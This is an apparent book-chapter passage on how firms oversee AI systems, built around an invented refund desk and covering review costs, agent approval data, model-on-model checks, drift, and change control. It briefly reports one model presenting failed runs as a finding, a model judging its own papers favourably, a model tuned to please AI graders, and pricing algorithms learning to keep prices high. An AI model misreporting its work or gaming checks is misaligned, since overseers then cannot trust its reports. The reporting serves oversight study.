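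### Did Klarna run short of variety?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began using an assistant built on OpenAI's models for customer service in early 2024. According to the company's press release, reprinted in FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations across 23 markets in its first month, two-thirds of all Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent. OpenAI, the supplier, says the assistant's tasks include refunds and returns, and that customers are as satisfied with it as with human staff. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement from the assistant and had changed how it hired.

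Klarna kept human staff available. The assistant took the straightforward requests so that people could concentrate on complex ones, according to *What Klarna’s AI Assistant Accomplished*, a blog post by the software vendor HubSpot. This could be an example of Ashby's law, if the assistant had enough responses for common requests but too few for the rest.

The launch figures are not enough to establish that, because they count conversations, not kinds of request. If 10 of 100 kinds make up two-thirds of the chats, an assistant that handles only those 10 leaves staff to handle the other 90. The figures also don't separate the assistant's skill from the ease of its cases. Spread over 700 people, 2.3 million conversations come to about 3,300 each, or one for every three minutes of a working month, but conversations had previously taken an average of 11 minutes. Either staff used to handle about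 four chats at once, or the assistant's conversations were simpler than the old average.

To show a shortage of variety, Klarna would have to sort the chats by type and find that failures clustered where the assistant had no suitable response, such as when it lacked permission to reopen a case. Failures scattered across ordinary requests would suggest that its answers were poor. The fall in repeat inquiries is mild evidence against a shortage in the chats it handled, although customers who give up also stop asking. Hiring people back after such a launch would not settle the question, as a company might rehire them because customers prefer to talk to a person.

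### When a review is worth its cost

A firm can calculate the cost of supervision more easily than it can count variety. At the refund desk, reviewing all 20,000 claims takes 1,000 hours and costs $30,000 a month. The reviewers catch 280 of the system's 400 errors, which prevents $16,800 of loss at $60 per error. Full review therefore costs the retailer $13,200 a month more than it saves.

Some reviews still pay. Let c be the cost of one review, p the probability that the system's decision is wrong, q the probability that the reviewer catches the error, and L the loss from it. The review pays if pqL > c, so the threshold is

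L = c/(pq).

One review costs $1.50, p is 0.02 and q is 0.7, so the threshold is about $107. This assumes that an error costs the full value of the claim and that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. If they reverse 1 percent of correct decisions, the net gain per dollar claimed falls from 1.4 cents to 0.42 cents and the threshold rises to about $357.

Setting a single threshold also means assuming that errors are equally likely in all claims. Suppose the system marks a tenth of the claims as doubtful, and these contain 60 percent of its errors. For simplicity, assume that the average claim in each group is still $60 and that reviewers introduce no new errors.

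| Claims | Number | Errors | Error rate | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as doubtful | 2,000 | 240 | 12% | $18 |
| Not marked | 18,000 | 160 | 0.9% | $241 |
| All together | 20,000 | 400 | 2% | $107 |

Reviewing every doubtful claim now costs $3,000 and prevents $10,080 of loss. The mandate's $200 threshold is about right for unmarked claims but far too high for doubtful ones. Reviewing a doubtful $40 claim is more worthwhile than reviewing an unmarked $220 claim.

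The calculation depends on the marks being informative, and a system that states its confidence may be wrong about that too. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, argues that authority should follow a system's validated record and not its stated confidence. In Dixon's model the firm acts on a weighted mix,

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation,

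where the reference comes from a process that the firm has validated separately. As evidence about the system accumulates, the firm adjusts α between 0 and 1. This suits quantities such as stock orders, which a firm can average, better than a choice to pay or refuse. Dixon tested the policy largely on synthetic data. It did best when the system's quality was improving, fragile or high, but when quality stayed poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions towards the reference did better.

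Dixon's argument implies that the retailer should check a random sample of unmarked refund claims every month, even though most of those reviews cost more than they save. Four hundred reviews cost $600. Without them, the retailer cannot know that the error rate among unmarked claims is 0.9 percent, and it has no basis for the $241 threshold.

### Approving each step or watching the whole

AI agents increase the number of decisions that a person might review, because each task involves many small actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for approval before each potentially risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval.

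A 97 percent approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands were probably safe. Plans also give people more to disagree with. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

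The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic was also comparing manual approval with an automated alternative it sells. Even so, a drop of that size within a session is hard to reconcile with the refund desk's assumption that reviewers stay equally alert all day. If q fell from 0.7 to 0.2 over a shift, the threshold for a worthwhile review would rise from $107 to $375.

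Many users had already reduced the number of approval requests themselves. Almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to let through nearly anything. A firm that counts its approval steps would not notice if its staff had disabled them this way.

Experienced users seem to watch the agent work instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time. The share passed 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among newcomers to about 9 percent among experienced users, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work between a user's messages. Users most often interrupted to supply missing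 technical context or a correction.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in the method of oversight rather than a loss of it, which is plausible. However, a user who approves nothing in advance has more occasion to interrupt, and the data do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many harmful actions they missed. Watching also works only if there is time to step in, so it suits an agent that edits a draft for 20 minutes better than one that sends a payment in a second.

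On Anthropic's wider platform, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones. Checking every step is less practical in a long task, so a firm may supervise simple tasks most closely, though they need it least. The agent can partly compensate by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right time.

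### When output doubles and reviewers do not

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to supervision as volume grew at a software company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the product. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month.

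| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in review | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total tripled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Reviews with a written comment increased by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. It looks as if each person could do only a fairly fixed amount of careful review, and the company met the extra demand with quick approvals and automation.

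He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review had added little. But these measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and the share of reversals can fall because developers make more changes. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so firms with older software may get different results.

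*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a vendor of engineering analytics, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, but review time rose by 91 percent and bug counts by 9 percent.

Code reviewers use AI to handle more work, but they delegate to it to different degrees. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25 percent used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention. Letting AI decide where to look saves the most time, but it also gives the AI authority over what people never see. A firm can test such a tool by having someone review a few of the changes it ranked lowest.

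### How many AI agents one person can supervise

Managers call the number of subordinates one person can supervise the *span of control*. As a first estimate for AI agents, a supervisor can handle at most 60/(rm) of them if each needs help r times an hour for m minutes at a time. An agent that asks four questions an hour, each taking three minutes to answer, uses 12 minutes of the supervisor's time, so five agents would fill the hour.

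Five would already be too many, because questions arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and handling times vary widely, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of u/(1 − u) times the average handling time, where u is the share of the supervisor's time spent handling questions.

| Agents | Supervisor's time in use | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 2 minutes |
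| 3 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Better agents may need less help. Among Anthropic staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. If each intervention took as long as before, one person could oversee about 60 percent more sessions. But the remaining interventions may be harder, and this estimate leaves out the time a supervisor needs to check work that the agent reports as finished.

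That checking can take up most of the job. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models its own staff's tasks and graded the results as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22 percent of its runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing, which a supervisor who read only the conclusions could easily have accepted.

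Newer models still take time to supervise. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees. Supervision time may fall abruptly once a model can do a task, as happened with basic charts, which Epoch dropped from the test and now partly automates. A firm should therefore set a separate span for each kind of task.

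Identical agents also tend to fail together. A manager of ten clerks can expect one or two to be struggling on a given day, but ten agents running the same model may all hit the same fault after an update. A manager who could comfortably supervise all ten the day before can then help only one at a time, while the other nine wait or, worse, keep working despite the fault.

### Using one model to check another

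Since people cannot review everything, firms increasingly use a second model to review decisions. If the model's check costs 2 cents per refund and catches 70 percent of errors, the threshold drops from $107 to $1.43. False alarms will add to the cost because someone has to look at them.

A second checking model helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. One checker that catches 70 percent of the desk's 400 errors leaves 120. Adding another with the same catch rate would leave 36 if its misses were unrelated to the first's, but all 120 if it missed exactly the same claims. A second copy of the same model lets the firm check more decisions, but it may not help the firm detect new kinds of error.

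A model that checks its own work may also favour it. In a Carnegie Mellon University test described by the business news site Inc. Russia, nine models wrote 135 papers on open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra judged all of them, including its own. Its own papers did best, with 11 judged free of violations, compared with six for the runner-up. Scientists who checked its verdicts agreed with it on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. GPT-6 Astra's own ranking is weak evidence that it wrote the best papers, but it may really have done so, which makes any bias hard to detect.

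A model may also learn what checkers reward. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives his impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. The risk is greatest when a firm keeps adjusting a system until it passes the same automated check, because the check is then no longer an independent test of the system.

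A checker bought from another supplier may still not be independent, since the two suppliers may train on much of the same material. The firm can measure independence by planting known errors and looking at those that the first check misses. If the second check catches these about as often as it catches errors in general, the two checks are close to independent on that kind of error.

Anthropic's experiment allows this calculation for a person and an automated check. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands it blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it let through, or 5 percent. The testers and the check therefore tended to miss the same commands, probably because some resembled harmless ones. Together they would have stopped 943, barely more than the automated check alone.

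Two checks may be less likely to make the same mistake if they use different evidence than if they use different models. At the refund desk, a second model that reads the same letter from a customer can be misled by the same false claim, while a simple program that looks up the courier's delivery record uses information the customer didn't write. The retailer should still test the two checks together with planted errors, and repeat the test whenever either one changes.

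## Keeping control as the system and its surroundings change

A test shows how a system behaved on the day of the test. *Drift* is a gradual change in a system's behaviour, or in the conditions its training data came from, that makes earlier tests out of date. An update by the supplier can suddenly have the same effect. At the refund desk, change can come from four sources. The delays in this table are rough estimates for the invented retailer.

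| What changes | Example | Earliest signal | If nobody looks for that signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | A new courier loses more parcels | The mix of claims shifts within days | Investigations reveal wrong decisions after weeks |
| The supplier's model | A new version reads the returns policy more strictly | Old test claims get different answers within hours | Complaints rise after weeks, or customers leave quietly |
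| The system's training data | Fraud that the system paid goes back into training as valid claims | A random check finds it within a month or two | Ordinary records may never show it |
| People's behaviour | Customers learn that claims under $200 need no human approval | Claims bunch just below $200 within weeks | Total payouts rise over months |

### Changes in the world and in the model

When the retailer switches to a worse courier, a daily count of claims by type will show more missing parcels almost at once, but not whether the system still decides those claims correctly. The system learned from years in which few parcels went missing, so it may now refuse honest customers. To find out, the retailer has to compare the system's decisions with what happened to the parcels. US bank regulators call this kind of comparison *outcomes analysis* in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on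 Model Risk Management* (2026). Tracing a parcel with the courier can take weeks, and the system keeps deciding claims in the meantime.

A supplier's update is easier to check, because the retailer can run the same old claims through both versions, but only if it knows about the update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84 percent of the time and the June version 51 percent. A firm relying on those answers would have received no error message. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the law firm Steptoe lists risks that ordinary technology controls may miss, including suppliers' systems whose capabilities change without the customer seeing it.

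### Learning only from the claims somebody checked

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies data in which earlier decisions determine which results anyone sees. For example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants release. Similarly, the 18,000 refund claims a month that the system does not mark as doubtful get no verdict from reviewers unless somebody samples them.

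Suppose fraudsters find a story that sounds ordinary, and the system pays 300 more false claims a month without marking any of them as doubtful. The error rate among unmarked claims nearly triples, from 0.9 to 2.6 percent, while the reviewers' figures for doubtful claims stay the same. If the retailer counts every paid claim as valid when it retrains the system, the next version will learn from 300 examples a month that claims telling this story are valid.

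The monthly random sample of 400 unmarked claims can reveal the problem. Reviewers who catch 70 percent of errors normally find two or three in such a sample, but would now find about seven. If the retailer investigates whenever they find six or more, it will notice the new fraud in about 72 percent of months and will have a false alarm roughly once every two years.

### Customers who learn what gets approved

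Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the name *performative prediction* to forecasts that change what they forecast. In their paper of that title, they examine what happens when a firm keeps retraining a system on behaviour the system has influenced.

Let p be the percentage of missing-parcel claims that the refund system predicts will be false. When p is low, the system pays readily, people hear about it, and more of them make false claims. Suppose the percentage that really are false is 18 − 0.8p, and the retailer retrains the system each month on the previous month's claims, all of them properly investigated. If the system starts by predicting 5 percent, 14 percent of claims are false. Retrained to predict 14 percent, it refuses more claims, fewer people make false ones, and only 6.8 percent are false. The percentage is 12.6 the next month and 8.0 the month after, and it eventually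 settles at 10.

If customers reacted more strongly, so that the true percentage was 22 − 1.2p, the balance point would still be 10, but the same start would lead to 16, then 2.8, then 18.6, each further from 10 than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if behaviour reacts weakly enough to the system. For a simple average like this one, the true percentage must change by less than p does.

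They also show that retraining may settle at a point that is not the best one for the firm. The forecast of 10 percent is correct there, but only for the customers that this policy attracts. If the retailer required couriers to photograph each delivery, perhaps only 3 percent of claims would be false, but the retailer could not learn this by retraining on past claims.

### When a correction comes too late

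Those swings come from basing corrections on old information, and a manager can cause them without retraining the system. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators and badly timed action among the ways a control loop fails. In the loop's standard form, given by Wang and colleagues, the correction equals the gap between goal and result multiplied by a number called the gain. The largest safe gain depends on how recent the measurement is.

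Suppose the refund desk overpays by $10,000 a month, and each month the manager adjusts the system's strictness by enough to remove k times the overpayment in the latest report. Let e(t) be the overpayment in month t. If the report is current,

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t).

The error dies away if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means that k must be above 0 and below 2. If the report is one month old,

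e(t + 1) = e(t) − k·e(t − 1).

Substituting e(t) = λᵗ gives λ² − λ + k = 0. When k is above 0.25, the two solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates. The swings shrink only if k is below 1.

| Month | Current report, k = 1.2 | Month-old report, k = 1.2 | Month-old report, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | −$2,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $400 | −$2,000 | $7,500 |
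| 3 | −$80 | −$14,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | $16 | −$11,600 | $3,125 |
| 5 | −$3 | $5,200 | $1,875 |
| 6 | $1 | $19,120 | $1,094 |

A negative figure means the desk wrongly refuses claims worth that amount. With a month-old report and k = 1.2, the manager is still tightening the system in month 2, when it is already too strict, and the swings grow by about 10 percent a month. The manager would probably blame the system for being erratic, although the same corrections would have worked with a current report. The limit on k falls further as reports get older, to 0.62 at two months and 0.45 at three.

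The manager can make smaller corrections, as in the last column, or find a signal that arrives sooner. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) compares control that waits for an error with control that responds to the error's cause, using a cow as an example. When the cow's blood cools, part of its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. But when cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin sense the cold, and it starts to warm itself before its blood cools. The retailer can likewise act early if its supplier announces updates in advance, or if the purchasing department tells the refund desk about the new courier before the first parcel goes missing.

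### Zillow's house-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought houses, renovated them lightly and resold them. To make an offer, it had to forecast what a house would sell for several months later. It found out how far off each forecast was only when the house sold, and it kept buying other houses in the meantime.

In the first half of 2021 American house prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast, and its houses sold for more than it expected. Then price growth slowed. According to its November 2021 letter to shareholders, Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032. It wrote down the value of its unsold houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Zillow closed its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, wrote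 that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company anticipated.

In the Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, Parker and Putzier (2021) reported that managers had pushed earlier that year to buy more houses and had raised the company's offers to do so. By their account, the market was turning just as Zillow corrected for having offered too little. The algorithm and the decision to expand both contributed, but the published figures do not show how much each did.

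The turn in the market cannot fully explain Zillow's write-down, because a competitor, Opendoor, bought about 15,000 houses in the same quarter without a comparable one. Opendoor then lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when rising interest rates hit house prices, so its better forecasts in 2021 did not protect it for long. Either company could have limited its exposure to an undetected error by capping the number of unsold houses it owned.

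### Pricing systems that learned to keep prices high

Zillow's errors at least appeared in its accounts as a loss. A pricing system can also change in a way that raises profit, and few managers would think to investigate that.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices and gradually shifted towards those that had earned the most profit. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. They typically ended up with 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own too, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. The threat of this response makes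 undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels hold together.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same thing at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. In an earlier version of the study, the rise began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how often and how fast stations changed their prices.

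Later studies dispute both how likely this is and what causes it. The programs in the simulation often needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, although a supplier could train a program in simulation first. Abada and Lambin argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) that high prices may arise without any strategy of punishment, because the programs stop experimenting too early.

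*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) found that the way a program learns has a large effect on the prices it sets. Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged kept prices high, while those that also worked out what other prices would have earned came much closer to competitive prices. Like the refund desk, the first group had results only for the choices they made.

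The long training time is also less reassuring now that language models have begun to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market, and it reached high prices within 300 rounds. Small changes in the wording of its instructions affected how high they went. To detect this behavior, a firm has to look at more than its own margin, for example by checking whether its system stops cutting prices once a particular competitor adopts similar software.

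### What a supervisor needs to know about the system

All these checks depend on people who know what normal behaviour looks like. Conant and Ashby's *good regulator theorem* is usually quoted as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved a narrower result, which does not establish that supervisors must understand what they supervise.

In their setting, the system is in some state s, the regulator picks a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z. They call regulation successful if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, measured by the entropy

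H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. The theorem states that the simplest regulator to reach the lowest possible entropy always gives the same response to the same state. Its responses are then a function of the system's states, r = h(s), and this is all that "model" means here.

The proof is by contradiction. If the best regulator sometimes answered one state with two responses that led to different outcomes, it could shift some probability towards whichever outcome was already more common. The outcomes would then vary less, so the regulator would not have been the best. Every response it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

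John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper possibly the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. A regulator that copies the state as its response would count as a model, even if it infers nothing. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though such regulators are more complicated than necessary. Outcomes can also be uniform but bad, as when a refund desk refuses every claim and its outcomes have an entropy of zero.

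*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of the good regulator theorem, in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings. But those beliefs may be trivial. For example, a bakery doesn't need a theory of its customers to bake fewer loaves after a day with many left over.

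Wentworth also shows that a regulator does need a model when it receives information at one time and uses it later, cannot store everything, and does not know in advance which of many problems it will face. The least it can store is then its best estimate of the system's state. These conditions describe a human supervisor fairly well. A reviewer cannot remember every past claim, and a general idea of where the system tends to go wrong helps when something odd happens.

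Conant and Ashby add that if the system's behaviour changes, the regulator's model has to change with it. Suppose the refund system makes 60 percent of its 400 monthly errors on late parcels. The reviewers know this, check those claims and catch 70 percent of the errors in them, or 168. An update then improves the system on late parcels but makes it worse on damaged goods, so late parcels now account for only 20 percent of the errors. Reviewers who still check only late parcels now catch 56 errors, and nobody could detect the problem from the overall error rate because the total is still 400. After each update, the reviewers need to be told which kinds of claim the system now gets wrong.

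### What the firm stops learning

In *Organizational Learning*, Argyris and Schön (1978) distinguished two ways an organisation corrects itself. In *single-loop learning*, people fix errors without changing the goal or policy. In *double-loop learning*, they also ask whether the goal or policy is right. A thermostat that switches on the heating at 68 degrees is an example of single-loop learning, while double-loop learning requires somebody to ask why it is set to 68.

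Ashby had described a similar arrangement for machines, and Wang and colleagues apply it to AI agents. A fast loop keeps results within set limits, and a slow loop changes the limits when results keep falling outside them. The slow loop needs a signal, which a system that works well may not produce. Suppose many customers claim for broken mugs, and the refund system correctly pays them all. Its error rate would look excellent, but a clerk handling the same claims would probably have noticed by the tenth claim that the packaging was too thin and told the warehouse.

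Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, argue that firms lose this kind of knowledge when machine learning replaces people. Staff doing the same job develop different methods and learn something about why each one works. A single trained system applies one method everywhere, based on statistical patterns, so the firm has fewer alternatives to compare and knows less about causes and context. They expect such firms to become more short-sighted, learning quickly from frequent recent cases and little from rare or distant ones. Their argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that conditions in the firm can weaken or strengthen the effect. However, a system that reads every claim could also find the broken mugs sooner than any clerk, if somebody sets it to look for patterns.

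The evidence that individuals lose skills is more direct. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm whose staff had long relied on software to manage clients' fixed assets. When the firm dropped the software, the staff found they could no longer do the work properly themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was in use.

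In medicine, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured such a loss in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. When working without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients but was not an experiment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

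New staff may never learn to do the work a firm has delegated to a system. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent.

The retailer can preserve some of its clerks' skill by having them settle a random 5 percent of claims without seeing the system's answer. If a clerk settles 20 claims an hour, this takes 50 hours a month and costs $1,500. The retailer can also use these decisions for testing and retraining, because the system did not influence them, and the clerks will see the broken mugs.

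### Testing a new version

To compare versions, the retailer needs a fixed set of past claims for which it knows the right answers, and a record of each version's model, instructions, permissions and saved memory. Steptoe notes that a change in an agent's authority or data access can alter its risk even if the model stays the same.

The reviewers should compare the old and new versions claim by claim, because two versions with the same error total can get different claims wrong. Suppose each version gets 20 of 1,000 test claims wrong, but only five of those claims are the same. The new version has fixed 15 errors and introduced 15 others, and the reviewers need to see the list of new ones. The retailer should also keep adding recent claims to the test set, because a fixed set gradually becomes less representative of current customers.

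After the test, the retailer can try the new version on 5 percent of live claims, or 1,000 a month. A faulty update that would cost $400,000 if used on all claims would then cost about $20,000. If an auditor investigates every claim in the trial, the retailer would expect to find about 20 errors at the old rate of 2 percent, give or take four or five by chance. A doubled error rate would produce about 40 errors and stand out clearly, but a rise to 2.5 percent would produce about 25, which could easily be due to chance.

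The retailer also learns little from a small trial about how customers will adapt, because too few of them meet the new version for word to spread. It should therefore expand the trial in stages and wait for investigated results at each one. If it moves from 5 to 50 percent before the first of these results arrive, it is again acting on old information.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

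Frequent improvement would be too expensive if every change had to be tested from scratch, but the original approval would be meaningless if the supplier could change anything afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out a compromise for medical devices that use AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

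The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. In the FDA's December 2024 version, the second part covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original device. The developers tested it only on patients whose data they had not used for training, and they checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

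A firm prevents a slow decline by requiring each new version to meet the original targets as well as comparing it with the last version. If the retailer accepted any version of its refund system whose error rate was at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the last one's, ten updates could double the rate from 2 to 4 percent.

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 machine learning-enabled devices the FDA authorised in 2024 included one. European law takes a similar approach. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, a substantial modification to a medical AI system requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance, but the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

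The retailer could write a short plan of the same kind for its refund desk.

| Change | Goes ahead if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | Errors on the test claims stay within 2 percent overall and 4 percent for each type of claim | A manager decides |
| Adjusting how strict the system is | The adjustment removes at most a quarter of the latest reported error | A manager decides |
| New model from the supplier | It passes the same tests and a one-month trial on 5 percent of claims | The old version stays in use |
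| New permission, new tool or higher cap | Never automatically | The retailer revises the mandate |

The third row works only if the supplier keeps the old version available, so the retailer has to settle that in the contract.

### Change rules for banks

Banks have managed changing models for longer than most firms. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The new guidance describes the general practice as validating a model before its first use and then monitoring whether it still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. If it does not, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. The same principles apply to models from suppliers, even if the suppliers keep the code secret.

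The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it covers a traditional credit-scoring model but not an agent that corresponds with customers and pays refunds.

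One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled that gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of failure, how autonomous it is and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under the framework, according to Steptoe, validating a system once may not be enough if updates, instructions or third parties can change its behaviour. The OCC does not require banks to follow the framework.

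State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published similar material, consisting of questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank may therefore have to explain how it controls changes to an AI agent even though no AI-specific rule sets out how to do so. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that federal regulators were already asking banks how they limit, monitor and audit their agents, and how they would shut them down.

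The law firm Mayer Brown explains what this means for contracts in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new name for AI. The OCC suggests that a bank document a system's purpose in testable terms before deployment and again after any material change. It adds that examiners may treat activity outside that purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Mayer Brown itself advises writing the limits into the supplier's contract and putting any expansion of an agent's access, connections or autonomy through the same change control as a new model.

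## Stopping the system and undoing what it did

Tests and staged trials keep most faulty versions of a system away from most customers. When a fault gets through anyway, the loss depends on how quickly the system acts, how long people take to stop it and how much they can take back. As a first estimate,

loss = r × h × T + I,

where r is the number of harmful actions per hour, h is the harm from each, T is the number of hours until somebody stops the system, and I is the harm that nobody can reverse, such as customers who leave for good. Any money the firm recovers comes off the first part.

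The refund desk receives about 28 requests an hour, with an average claim of $60. In the worst case, the system wrongly approves all of them. Leaving out I, the retailer would lose:

| Requests per hour | Stopped after 10 minutes | Stopped after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | $280 | $16,800 |
| 2,800 | $28,000 | $1,680,000 |

At the ordinary rate, the faulty update in the override example would take ten days to cause the $400,000 loss, so a weekly look at the accounts might catch it. At 100 times that rate, it would take less than two and a half hours. The daily cap of $40,000 would stop payments after 14 minutes, probably before anyone had read the first alert.

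### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

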